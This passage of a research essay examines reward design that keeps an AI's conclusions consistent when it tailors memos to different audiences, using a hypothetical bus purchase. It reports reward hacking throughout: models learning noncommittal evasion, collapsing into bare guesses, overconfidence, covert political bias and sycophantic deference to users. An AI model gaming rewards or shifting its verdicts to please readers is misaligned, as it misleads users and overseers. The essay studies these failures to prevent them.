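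The question has to be about what readers now think themselves. If they report what a memo recommends, as the blinded reader did earlier, they will say "buy, 70%" for both slanted memos.

The same kind of reader must also judge both memos. Members of the association and the clean-air group would probably disagree about the buses before reading anything, and the penalty would mistake their disagreement for the model's slant. One solution is to show each memo to separate, randomly chosen halves of a mixed panel. The estimates below are invented, but they show how the test might work:

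| Pair | Whole memo (association, clean-air) | Opening only (association, clean-air) |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Faithful reframing | 68%, 72% | 60%, 85% |
| 1, with the verdict and a fact on each side first | 68%, 72% | 67%, 72% |
| 3. Slant by emphasis | 55%, 80% | 25%, 85% |

The line works well for whole memos. Readers of the faithful pair end up 4 points apart, and readers of the slanted pair end up 25 points apart. If we leave the risks aside, any λ between about 0.24 and 2.5 would rank the faithful pair above both the slanted and the generic one. The test allows much more tailoring than a strict limit on emphasis would, because the clean-air group can still read about fumes first.

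But the original faithful pair fails on its openings, because a reader who stops after the passage on fumes and noise has read only about benefits. The version in the second row fixes this by changing two sentences. I would not count that as a loss of legitimate framing, since each reader loses very little.

 

Both memos can still go straight on to what their readers care about most.

Vivid descriptions are harder to judge. Suppose the clean-air memo explains what diesel fumes do to children's lungs, and readers' estimates rise to 80%. If the explanation contains evidence relevant to the purchase, it belongs in both memos. If it only makes a known fact more striking, the rise is the kind of effect the line is meant to limit. The test would penalise the memo either way, so someone would still have to decide which remedy applies.

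To catch a slant that both memos share, a third group could read a plain list of the six facts with the model's 70% conclusion. The penalty could then depend on how far the estimate from each memo's readers is from the third group's estimate.

Running the test with human readers would be expensive. If individual estimates typically vary by 15 points around the average, detecting a 5-point gap four times out of five takes about 140 readers for each memo. That is practical for auditing a finished model but not for scoring every reply in training, so most of the readers would have to be simulated.

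Simulated readers can be harder or easier to mislead than real ones. When Cahyono had GPT-6 Luna play the user and make a plan from each answer, between 20% and 23% of the plans were harmful or uninformed in every condition, even where critical warnings were missing. A capable model can fill the gaps from its own knowledge, which a worried person with a generator may not be able to do. But in *TruthTrap* (2026), models' answers matched the option suggested by a true but misleading hint up to 77% of the time. A simulated reader is useful only if it is misled about as easily as the real audience, so designers would need to compare its estimates with people's on a sample of memos, and repeat the comparison as training changes how the model writes.

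Even an accurate reader would give pair 4 a low penalty, because two memos that recommend nothing and lean neither way can leave both groups of readers with the same estimate.

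## Can a model pass by committing to nothing?

Two memos that recommend nothing can't contradict each other, so a model can pass many tests for drift by never reaching a conclusion. Whether it learns to do this depends on how the reward for a noncommittal memo compares with the reward for a faithful one.

### When a larger penalty makes evasion pay

Suppose the faithful bus memos score 0.8 for tailoring and a vaguer version of pair 4 scores 0.6. The faithful memos give the same conclusion, but the measure of drift makes mistakes. If the blinded reader gets one memo in 40 wrong, the two records will disagree about 5% of the time, so D averages 0.05. We assume the reader never mistakes "a case on both sides" for a recommendation, which makes D zero for the noncommittal pair. Evasion then earns the higher reward if

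0.6 > 0.8 − 0.05λ

which is true once λ exceeds 4.

A designer who sees a model drifting will naturally raise λ, but above 4 the noncommittal pair gets a higher reward than the faithful one. This threshold falls as the measure gets noisier, to 2 if D averages 0.1 for faithful memos and to 1 if it averages 0.2. A single generic memo sent to both groups also beats the faithful pair above a similar threshold, but it gets a lower reward if tailoring is scored well. Noncommittal memos can still look well tailored, since one can discuss value for money and the other public health.

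Models learn this kind of evasion when they are penalized for unsupported claims. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, rewarded a small Qwen model only if every sentence in its answer had support. The share of answers that passed rose from 21.4% to 41.2%, but coverage of the points a good answer should include fell from 45.9% to 33.4%. A DeepSeek model's coverage fell from 36.4% to 16.3%. In early runs its answers shrank within a few training steps, so the researchers added a penalty for very short ones.

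*Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the same strategy and a remedy that backfired. The reward included a bonus for answers that a judge found more informative than the untrained model's. But the judge tended to prefer the trained model's shorter answers, probably because the untrained model's longer ones contained so many errors.

Keeping λ below 4 does not guarantee safety, because GRPO standardises rewards within each group of replies. Suppose every memo in a group gets the same tailoring score, but half have an average D of 0.05 and the noncommittal half have 0. The rewards then differ only because of D, and standardising gives the noncommittal half +1 and the other half −1, whether λ is 4 or 0.004.

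Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) describe this effect in general in *Multi-Reward Hacking* and show how much damage it can do. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics with one reward for a correct answer and another for using fewer than 200 tokens. The model ended up giving bare guesses about nine tokens long. It solved 22.0% of new problems within four attempts, compared with 63.4% when trained on correctness alone. Cutting the brevity reward to a tenth of the total did not help (21.3%).

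They also prove, for a simplified version of GRPO, that training settles on the easier of two rewards if the formula treats them alike. In the bus example, zero drift is the easier reward because a model can earn it by writing memos that recommend nothing. The experiments covered only mathematics and programming, but Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) found that fixed weights also favoured the easiest rewards in writing with citations and in open-ended tasks (*Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*).

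### Two measures of political consistency

Phan and colleagues' political training is the fullest attempt to reward balance without rewarding evasion. They looked for *covert* bias, where a model takes no side openly but treats the two sides differently. For example, GPT-5.5 wrote a ten-point critique of Christianity when asked, but when asked to criticise Islam, it declined to write a "blanket attack" and offered a narrower critique with more caveats.

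Their test set has 50 pairs of topics, such as Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan, or gun control and Second Amendment rights. For each topic, the model has to say that it is good, bad, right or wrong, in response to five differently worded prompts. This gives 1,000 pairs of replies, which GPT-5.5 judges in two ways:

- *Sentiment Consistency* measures whether the rhetoric is even. The judge reads both replies together and looks for differences, using a list of 38 techniques such as burying a fact in mid-paragraph or doubting only one side's evidence.
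- *Helpfulness Consistency* measures whether each reply does what the prompt asked. The judge reads one reply at a time and marks it down for refusing, hedging, moralising or arguing the opposite case.

The second name is misleading, because the score is average helpfulness. Only the first measure compares the two replies. On the second, a model that fully helps one side and refuses the other gets 50%, the same as a model that half-helps both.

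A model that is equally cautious about everything scores well on sentiment but badly on helpfulness, while a model that argues for whatever the prompt asks does the reverse. Phan and colleagues report that training on the balance reward alone pushed the model to hedge, refuse and present both sides without deciding, while training on the helpfulness reward alone pushed it to adopt whatever stance the prompt requested and left the covert bias in place.

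Caution can also make an existing model look balanced. Claude 3 Opus had the highest sentiment score of any existing model tested, 48.6%, but its helpfulness score was only 24.4%.

### Multiplying balance by substance

The training prompts came from Wikipedia's list of controversial issues, which the researchers narrowed to about 500 political topics. Half of the 1,000 prompts were questions about how good or bad a particular position, policy or person was, and a judge rewarded direct, well-supported answers. The other half were just requests to "Tell me about" a topic, and a second judge scored those replies for both balance and substance.

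To define balance, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote two *anchors* for each topic, one with a subtle left-wing slant and one with a subtle right-wing slant. The judge placed each reply on a scale from 1 (as slanted as the left anchor) to 5 (as slanted as the right anchor), with 3 as the midpoint. It also scored the reply's substance from 0 to 2. The reward converts both scores to points and multiplies them:

| | No evaluation, or a broken reply (0 points) | Sits on the fence (1 point) | Reaches a real verdict (3 points) |
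|---|---|---|---|
| **Balanced (4 points)** | 0 | 4 | 12 |
| **Somewhat slanted (2 points)** | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| **As slanted as an anchor (1 point)** | 0 | 1 | 3 |

Because the reward multiplies the points, a balanced reply with no evaluation scores zero. If the reward added them, that reply would score 4 out of 7, the same as a heavily slanted reply with a real verdict. Under multiplication, a balanced reply that sits on the fence scores 4, less than the 6 for a slightly slanted reply that reaches a verdict. But it still outscores a heavily slanted reply with a verdict, so a model whose verdicts are all still heavily slanted would score higher by writing a balanced reply that doesn't decide.

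The idea comes from OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), which multiplies a helpfulness score by a safety score, each between 0 and 1. A dangerous reply therefore earns nothing even if it is helpful, and a safe but useless reply earns little. Phan and colleagues replaced the safety score with one for political balance.

Their training never compares two of the model's own replies, although the test does. Training scores each reply for balance by its position between two fixed anchors, so the reward lacks the drift penalty that a counterfactual pair needs.

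### How well it worked

After training, Qwen3-14B scored 61.5% for sentiment and 95.1% for helpfulness, ahead of every leading model in the main comparison. The best of those, Grok 4.1 Fast, scored 47.4% and 87.6%. Gemini supplied the rewards in training and GPT-5.5 judged the test, which reduces the risk that the model had only learned to satisfy one judge. Three other judges also ranked the trained model first, though its sentiment score fell to 45.2% with the strictest of them.

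One of the five test wordings ("Tell me how good" something is) is almost identical to the training prompts. The trained model's helpfulness was at least 92% with every wording, so the results do not depend on that one.

Phan and colleagues also ran three tests on outside data:

- **Opposing requests.** On a public set of paired political requests from Anthropic, the share that the model handled even-handedly rose from 82% to 98%. Refusals fell from 4% to none.
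- **The value of lives.** The model chose between outcomes affecting different groups, which shows how many lives in one group it treats as equal to a life in another. Across racial groups, the average distance from equal value fell from a factor of about 38 to about 3.
- **Policy preferences.** On a scale where Bernie Sanders is at −11.4 and Mitt Romney at +9.5, the model moved from −8.1 to −5.0.

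The first two suggest that the training taught something broader than how to score well with the judge. The third is a problem for conclusion invariance, because the model's own policy choices moved towards the centre. Suppose the anchors for the bus question were a memo in favour of buying and a memo against. The midpoint would be close to 50%, but the model's conclusion is 70% in favour. A reward for the midpoint could make the two memos agree by changing the conclusion in both. A reward for audience-specific framing should instead aim for the conclusion the model reaches when the prompt names no audience.

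An instruction alone did much less than training. Anthropic gives Claude Opus 4.7 a public system prompt on even-handedness in its web interface. Adding a version of that prompt raised the sentiment score from 39.3% to 50.8% but lowered the helpfulness score from 64.3% to 52.4%, so the average barely changed. Helpfulness fell partly because the prompt includes an instruction to end persuasive texts with opposing views, which the judge can count as hedging under the definition of helpfulness.

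The anchors are the weakest part of the method. If one is more slanted than the other, the trained model learns an off-centre idea of balance. Some models are also much worse than others at writing anchors. Of the pairs GPT-5.5 wrote, 55.4% were hard or impossible to tell apart, compared with about 2% of Gemini's. The researchers have not tried anchors written by people.

They also tested only single replies, mostly about American politics. They acknowledge that bias might appear only after many turns, for example when a user hints at a political opinion during an unrelated conversation. That case is closer to stance drift than their experiment, which varied the political side of the topic but not the reader.

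### Multiplying in the bus example

A similar reward for the bus memos could multiply the scores for tailoring, agreement between the conclusions, and commitment. As in the political training, fence-sitting gets a third of the full commitment score. The table compares this product with the subtracted penalty at λ = 6, which is high enough to favor evasion.

| Pair | T | D | Commitment | T − 6D | Commitment × T × (1 − D) |
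|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Faithful reframing | 0.80 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| 2. Opposite recommendations | 0.90 | 1 | 1 | −5.10 | 0 |
| 3. Slant by emphasis | 0.85 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.81 |
| 4. No commitment | 0.60 | 0 | ⅓ | 0.60 | 0.20 |

Multiplying moves the noncommittal pair from first place to third and puts the slanted pair first. But the noncommittal pair still ranks above the pair with opposite recommendations, which scores zero. If every committed pair the model wrote were contradictory, GRPO would reinforce noncommittal answers.

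Li and colleagues had a similar problem when they rewarded only answers that were both correct and brief, which amounts to multiplying two yes-or-no scores. The model again collapsed into guessing. The version that worked gave full marks for a short correct answer, half marks for a long correct answer, and nothing for a wrong answer. The model then solved 58.1% of problems within four attempts, and its answers were 44% shorter than after training on correctness alone.

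Phan and colleagues' reward has the same structure, since a reply with a real verdict earns at least 3 points however slanted it is. For the buses, replacing 1 − D with 1 − 0.75D would give the opposite pair 0.225, slightly more than the noncommittal pair. Rewarding contradictory advice more than no advice seems wrong, but the model would at least keep making recommendations that further training could correct.

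Multiplying scores can also be too harsh. Wang and colleagues report that when one unsupported sentence cancelled all the credit for coverage, the models did poorly on new kinds of task. They got the best overall balance by adding the scores, with weights of 0.5 for support, 0.4 for coverage and 0.1 for relevance. Commitment is a more suitable score to multiply by, because a memo needs only one clear sentence to state a recommendation, while almost any long answer can fail a test that requires every sentence to have support.

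The judge still has to recognise whether a reply commits to a conclusion. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) examined 53,447 cases in which a judge gave credit that three stronger judges unanimously rejected. In 17.9% of them, the judge had inferred a required claim that the reply never stated. A judge checking for commitment might likewise read a page of praise for electric buses as a recommendation to buy them.

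### Hedging for everyone or for one reader

Both answers in Pair 4 hedge, so the conclusion stays the same but is uninformative. The natural remedy is to reward commitment. A model can also hedge more for one audience than for the other, which is stance drift in confidence. For example, it might tell the association that the buses "may be worth buying" and the clean-air group that they are "clearly worth buying".

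The simplest way to detect this is to count words. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) uses a list of hedges, such as "might", "perhaps" and "probably", and a list of boosters, such as "clearly" and "definitely". It ignores a word that closely follows a negation, so "not clearly" doesn't count as confident. Comparing the rates in the two memos would catch a model that writes "may" in one and "clearly" in the other. But the count would rate "there is a case on both sides" as more confident than "the council should probably buy the buses (70%)", because only the second contains a hedge on the list.

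A better approach is to convert each phrase into a level of confidence. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) does this by having several language models estimate how confident each hedging phrase sounds, which gives a range of values. The drift penalty could then compare "on balance" in one memo with "70%" in the other, although designers would need to check whether both groups of readers understand the phrase the same way.

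Misplaced hedging also affects what people do. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), people decided whether to accept a model's statements. Hedging all the incorrect statements and no others cut acceptance of them from 59% to 34%, while acceptance of correct statements barely changed. When a model chose what to hedge, it mistakenly hedged some correct statements, and acceptance of those fell from 87% to 49%. The overall effects of the model's own hedges weren't statistically significant, so the size of that drop is uncertain. Still, a memo that hedges only for the taxpayers' association could leave its members less willing to accept the same recommendation.

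A model can adapt its style to an audience without changing how confident it sounds. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) includes an editing prompt that requires a model to match a target style while keeping the exact confidence of every sentence. The same rule would suit the bus memos.

### Telling evasion from real doubt

Hedging is right when the evidence is weak. To tell it from evasion, we can again use a baseline that names no audience, this time comparing stated confidence:

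| | Association | Clean-air group | No audience named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warranted doubt | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| Hedging for everyone | No view, or 50% | No view, or 50% | 70% |
| Hedging for one audience | 55% | 70% | 70% |
| Shared overconfidence | 90% | 90% | 70% |

Comparing the two memos only with each other would catch just the case in the third row. The baseline should come from a copy of the model saved before training, so that training cannot make the baseline evasive too.

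The model's confidence should also be an explicit number, since its spontaneous wording is a poor guide to how likely it is to be wrong. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models hedged in 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. As a way of telling the two apart, hedging scored 0.56, where 0.5 is chance. When a question was ambiguous, only 5.7% of answers stated an assumption or mentioned the missing context.

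An explicit number can still be wrong. If it matches the number the model gives when no audience is specified, the audience did not change the model's confidence, but checking whether that confidence was justified requires comparing it with outcomes.

### Can a reward for commitment cause overconfidence?

If a noncommittal answer earns only a third of the credit for a real verdict, the model has a reason to sound surer than it is. Phan and colleagues' training judges partly guard against this. One accepts a qualified verdict as a real one, and the other doesn't give its top score to replies that use extreme language. But the judge behind the 95.1% helpfulness score gives full marks only to replies with at most a brief caveat, and it gives credit for persuasive devices such as emotional appeals. It isn't instructed to check whether the confidence is justified, so a model could score highly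 by arguing a weak case well.

Ordinary reward models already strongly favor confident answers. Fein and colleagues gave five of them the same wrong answers with and without a statement of uncertainty. The uncertain version should score higher, since it is less misleading. On one set of multiple-choice mathematics questions, Skywork's Llama model scored it higher only 0.7% of the time. It scored an uncertain correct answer above a confident wrong one only 26.5% of the time. Removing the direction in its activations that corresponded to expressed uncertainty raised those figures to 60.2% and 68.1%. If an unmodified reward model of this kind supplied T, an extra reward for commitment would add to the existing pressure to sound certain.

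Detailed rubrics can have a similar effect. Mahmoud and colleagues classified 12,956 rubric items and found that 90.2% of the weight rewarded a reply for including something, such as a fact or disclaimer. Only 8.6% went to checking correctness or penalising unwanted content. Training with a strong judge raised their medical model's rubric score, but when three leading models compared its replies with the untrained model's without using the rubric, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4% of prompts. Completeness rose by 1.07 points on a seven-point scale, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, and the replies contained more false claims.

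The researchers suggest that it is much easier for a rubric to list what a good answer includes than to list all the ways an answer might be overconfident or subtly wrong. They did not measure overconfidence separately, and their analysis doesn't prove that the rubric's structure caused the decline. But a rubric can include an item like "states a clear recommendation" without checking whether the stated confidence is justified.

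### Rewarding the right amount of confidence

Where the correct answer is known, the reward can penalise both evasion and overconfidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had models state a confidence q with each answer. The reward, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out, is

R = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has a 70% chance of being correct, the expected reward is 0.49 when the model states 70%, 0.45 when it states 50%, and 0.40 when it claims certainty. The model does best by reporting its real chance of being right.

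The form of the penalty matters because some alternatives to squared error would reward a new kind of evasion. A logarithmic penalty, for example, also favours honest confidence, but an answer with a 50% chance of being correct would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would earn 0, so the model would do better by not trying. Under the squared penalty, the honest attempt earns 0.25 on average and the deliberate error still earns 0.

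Damani and colleagues found that rewarding only correctness made models' confidence less accurate, because it didn't discourage guessing. Adding the squared penalty made their confidence much more accurate without reducing answer accuracy, including on kinds of question that weren't in the training data. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) adds that even carefully designed confidence rewards can leave a model somewhat overconfident or underconfident, depending on which reward the designer chooses.

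A simpler method is to score "I don't know" above a wrong answer but below a correct one. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty of f for a wrong answer. Answering has the higher expected score only if the model's chance of being right exceeds f/(1 + f), which is 50% for a penalty of 1 and 75% for a penalty of 3. A model that is 70% confident should therefore answer when the penalty is 1 and decline when it is 3. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for declining can cut wrong answers significantly without a severe loss of performance. However, the council needs more than an answer or a refusal, because it learns more from "buy, at 70%" than from a plain "buy" or "I don't know".

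The bus purchase has no known answer to train on, and even years later nobody will see how the diesel buses would have performed. The council could check parts of the case sooner, such as the running costs after the first year or the range in the first winter. A designer could train the model's confidence on forecasts like these, and use the drift penalty to keep that confidence the same in both memos. It is unknown whether good calibration on such forecasts would carry over to the recommendation.

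## Does it help to fix the conclusion before naming the audience?

Comparing two tailored memos with a version written for no particular reader can expose hedging or overconfidence that the memos share. So far only the grader has used such a version. In a two-step design, the model would write this version first, fixing its conclusion before it is told who the reader is, and then write the tailored text from that conclusion.

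Forensic laboratories work in a similar order. Under *linear sequential unmasking*, an examiner analyses the fingerprint from the crime scene before seeing the suspect's prints. According to *Biased and Biasing*, the FBI's laboratory adopted a more linear approach partly because investigators found circular reasoning behind one of its misidentifications.

### The algorithm

For each request:

1. Remove the audience and its wishes. Keep the question and every fact that affects the answer.
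2. Have the model write a short statement s, giving its verdict, confidence, conditions and the material facts. Save it.
3. Show the model s and the audience a, and sample several tailored texts y_i.
4. Have an informed judge score how well each text suits its readers, and a blinded reader record the text's conclusion and facts. D(y_i, s) is the distance between that record and s.
5. Give each text the reward r_i = T(y_i, a) − λD(y_i, s), and update the model on the tailored texts only.

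The last step could also multiply the scores. *COPE* (2026) multiplies a personalisation score by a task-completion score from an evaluator that ignores the user's preferences, so a reply that fails the task scores zero, however well it suits the user.

For the bus memo, the statement would be "buy, at 70%", followed by the six facts. The model would then write separately for the taxpayers' association, opening with money, and for the clean-air group, opening with fumes.

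The table scores the memos with the earlier weights, 0.4 for the recommendation and 0.1 for each fact. For a single memo, D is the total weight of the claims the memo contradicts or omits, plus the gap between the memo's probability and the statement's.

| Memos | D between the two memos | D from the statement (association, clean-air) |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Faithful reframing | 0 | 0, 0 |
| 2. Opposite recommendations | 0.8 | 0.8, 0 |
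| 3. Slant by emphasis | 0 | 0, 0 |
| 4. No commitment | 0 | 0.4, 0.4 |
| Both recommend buying, at 90% | 0 | 0.2, 0.2 |
| Both recommend against buying, at 70% | 0 | 0.8, 0.8 |

In the last two rows, both memos have drifted from the statement in the same way, so comparing them with each other would not reveal the drift. Comparing each memo with the statement also shows which one moved in pair 2.

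A fixed target also stops the penalty from rewarding the two groups' memos for agreeing on a verdict that departs from the statement. But GRPO's standardising still cancels the penalty if every memo in a group departs from the statement by the same amount. That should happen less often when the statement is in the model's context as it writes.

The statement fixes the facts but not how much space each one gets, so the slanted memos still receive no penalty, and their higher tailoring score would still rank them first.

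### Settling the verdict before changing the tone

Researchers have tested fixing the conclusion first mainly through prompts. Isley and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, the two models in their moral-advice study with the most room to become more receptive. In one condition, they used a system prompt to describe receptive language and tell the model that using it did not mean conceding. In the other, the model answered the post as usual and then rewrote its draft. For the rewrite, they told it to state the same verdict "just as clearly", keep the reasons and add no facts.

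The deference scores below come from 200 posts. As before, 0.5 means that the poster's voice made no difference on average.

| Model | Deference, no instruction | Deference, told to be receptive | Deference, draft then rewrite | Gain in receptiveness from draft then rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 1.4 standard deviations |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 2.1 standard deviations |

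A score of 0.56 means that Claude was softer on the poster more often than it was harsher, by 12 percentage points. Without the instruction, it was harsher more often, by 6 points. Drafting first removed almost all of that shift. Plain prompting also made the replies more receptive, but Isley and colleagues don't report by how much, so we can't tell whether drafting first reduced that gain.

The benefit to readers may be small, since this method produced the model-written replies that gained so little in the survey described earlier. The comparison of verdicts also ignored hedging, so the deference score would not reflect a loss of confidence.

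More importantly, the model could see the user's post when it wrote its draft, unlike in the algorithm. This worked because both models were already close to 0.5. Llama 4 Scout started at 0.56, and a faithful rewrite of its drafts would have kept that deference.

Li, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, give a stronger reason to keep the first step blind to the audience. They had seven models judge posts from the same forum presented as somebody else's story, then reply to those posts presented as the user's own. In the replies to users, the models dropped between 27.7% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) and 46.3% (Llama 3.3 70B) of their critical verdicts. When the system prompt also described the user's recent mood, Gemini 2.5 Flash dropped another 17 to 25 percentage points. On posts that stated an opinion, the models often avoided taking a side instead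 of endorsing the user's view.

These shifts are far larger than the ones Isley and colleagues measured, perhaps partly because Li and colleagues changed more than the reader between prompts. They explicitly asked for an evaluation in the first condition and supplied only the post in the second. They also tested mostly older models. Still, a draft written to the user can contain the concession that the design is supposed to prevent. In an example from Pulipaka and colleagues, a user has changed the locks and warned business contacts about a relative, and asks to be told that this was proportionate. Grok 4.6's first reply agrees with more certainty than the evidence supports. Using that reply as the fixed statement would preserve that overconfidence.

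Li and colleagues asked for each model's independent verdict using five wordings of the prompt and took the majority answer. The same precaution would help in step 2, since one unlucky sample would otherwise set the target for every memo.

### Listing the essential points before seeing the profile

Cahyono's two-stage answer hides more from the first step. The model sees the question and the saved facts, such as the attached garage in the generator example, but not the description of the user's preferences. It lists one to three points the user must know. It then sees the whole profile and writes a simple answer that has to include those points, plus a line saying more details are available.

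The table gives the share of answers that missed a critical item in the earlier test with an anxious user who wanted simple answers. The first column is for answers with neither the profile nor the request.

| Model | Neutral memory | No remedy | One-line instruction | Two-stage answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 16% | 68% | 58% | 44% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 7% | 47% | 31% | 19% |
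| GLM-5.3 Flash | 9% | 37% | 26% | 16% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4% | 26% | 26% | 17% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 4% | 23% | 13% | 10% |

The two-stage answer reversed 41% to 75% of the increase over neutral memory. The instruction reversed 0% to 53%, and mostly made models admit that they had left something out. Claude Haiku 5.5 is the only model for which the difference between the last two columns is too small to be statistically reliable. Silent omissions were rare with either remedy, but both prompts told the model to say when it had left details out.

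No model returned to within 5 points of its neutral level. The models could have lost the missing items in the first step, by choosing the wrong points, or in the second, by dropping one despite the instruction. For a bus memo, a program could distinguish these failures by comparing the statement with the council's six facts before any tailoring begins.

The two-stage method also affected answers to the twenty questions that depend on the user's priorities, such as whether to buy term or whole life insurance. The share of DeepSeek's answers that picked an option without explaining the trade-off fell from 60% to 15%. Haiku's share fell from 40% to zero and Gemini's from 35% to 5%, while GLM's stayed at 15%. These figures are rough because they are based on one answer per question, but they suggest that listing the considerations first makes a model less likely to leave them out of its recommendation.

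### Removing the reader and checking the rewrite

*Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the system closest to the algorithm. The system finds statements such as "I am a high school student" in a prompt, asks a language model whether each one affects the correct answer, and deletes those that don't. The model then answers the remaining question. An optional last stage restyles the answer for the user and checks that its meaning is unchanged. If the check fails, the user gets the neutral answer.

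Across three models and four benchmarks, the first two stages reduced the differences in performance between 18 kinds of user by 51% to 94%. Large reductions are unsurprising, because once the identity is removed, nearly every user has asked the same question. The original differences were also mostly small. On TruthfulQA, Llama 3.3's accuracy for a given kind of user typically differed from its average by 0.89 percentage points before the two stages and 0.15 after.

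The restyling stage is a better test of the design. Zhang and colleagues compared answers written for high-school students with those written for people with PhDs. An ordinary instruction to adapt the style widened the gap in reading level, but it also widened the gap in answer quality on two of the three benchmarks. Restyling a finished answer changed the reading level substantially and kept the quality gap small. But most of these questions had short, checkable answers, and it is easier to confirm that an answer is still "option 2" than that a memo still conveys 70%.

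If the neutral fallback answer earned a high reward during training, the model could learn to fail the check. Giving that answer a low tailoring score should discourage this.

Training the second step looks feasible. *Reflective Personalization Optimization* (2025) trains a separate model to rewrite a generic answer in the user's style, first by imitation and then with reinforcement learning. That method is meant for personal style, so a designer would still have to add the penalty for departing from the original conclusion.

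### The first statement needs its own reward

If the model writes the statement and the memo in a single reply, GRPO reinforces both whenever the memo scores well. The model could then learn to write statements that make it easier for the memo to please readers. The easiest such statement is "there is a case on both sides", because a memo that recommends nothing matches it exactly and D is zero. The statement would then be vague because training rewarded vagueness, even though the model had not seen the audience when writing it.

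The designer should therefore sample the statement separately and not apply the tailoring reward to it. A copy of the model saved before training could write the statement instead, as with the confidence baseline, but that would preserve any errors the copy already makes.

If the model does learn to write better statements, the reward for them could have three parts: accuracy where an outcome is known, commitment, and coverage of a verified list of facts. Commitment is easier to check here than in a memo, because a program can check whether the verdict and probability are filled in. But the model could meet that requirement by writing 50% every time. The squared penalty described earlier only weakly deters this, since a model that is 70% sure loses just 0.04 by writing 50%. The bus purchase has no known outcome, so the penalty provides no deterrent there.

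If the statement is wrong, both memos will be wrong too, and D will reward them for being faithful to it. But the council would at least have one statement to check, instead of having to find a different error in each memo.

### When should the reader's circumstances reopen the conclusion?

Removing the audience can also remove a fact that matters. If the neighbouring council's long rural routes are deleted along with its name, the statement will recommend buses that may not have the range for them. Zhang and colleagues checked 500 of their rewritten questions by hand and found that 98.8% had kept what was essential and removed what was not. In one of the failures, the rewrite deleted "woman" from a question about what it means when a woman has short hair. They prompt the model to keep a detail when in doubt, which is sensible for the buses too, since an unnecessary detail does less harm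 than a missing range requirement.

The model will learn some facts only after it has written its statement. The £2m depot quotation should make it reconsider the conclusion for both groups, but the rural routes should make it do so only for the neighbouring council. The association's dislike of spending should affect only the second step, when the model frames the conclusion for its audience.

Just asking the model to reconsider may not work well. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 3 12B about the latitudes of cities, gave it advice supposedly from another model, and let it answer again. It changed its answer 13.1% of the time when it could see its first answer, and 32.5% when it couldn't. This tendency to keep a visible answer helps to hold a conclusion steady while the tone changes,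 but it could also make a model ignore the £2m. In the same study, models also made the opposite error, giving advice that contradicted them more weight than Bayes' rule allows.

A safer procedure would be to add the new fact to the original question in neutral words and have a fresh copy of the model write a new statement without seeing the old one or the association's objection. If the conclusion changes, every memo that the fact affects needs rewriting.

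Linear sequential unmasking has a similar rule. As *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making* describes it, examiners may revise their first analysis after seeing the suspect's material, but only within limits, and they should document the changes. Here, a log of the old statement, the new fact and the new statement would document each change. If the conclusions reopened for the association nearly always moved towards "don't buy", an auditor would have good reason to check what was being counted as a fact.

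The model that writes the memo should not decide when to reopen the conclusion, because the tailoring reward encourages it to do so without good grounds. *PersonaDual* (2026) trains one model to choose between objective and personalised reasoning according to the question and the user's profile. If such a model were rewarded for pleasing readers, it might learn to treat "members value low taxes" as a fact about the buses. Instead, the writing model could propose a fact by quoting it from the request, and a separate judge that isn't told what the readers want could decide whether the fact bears on the council's question.
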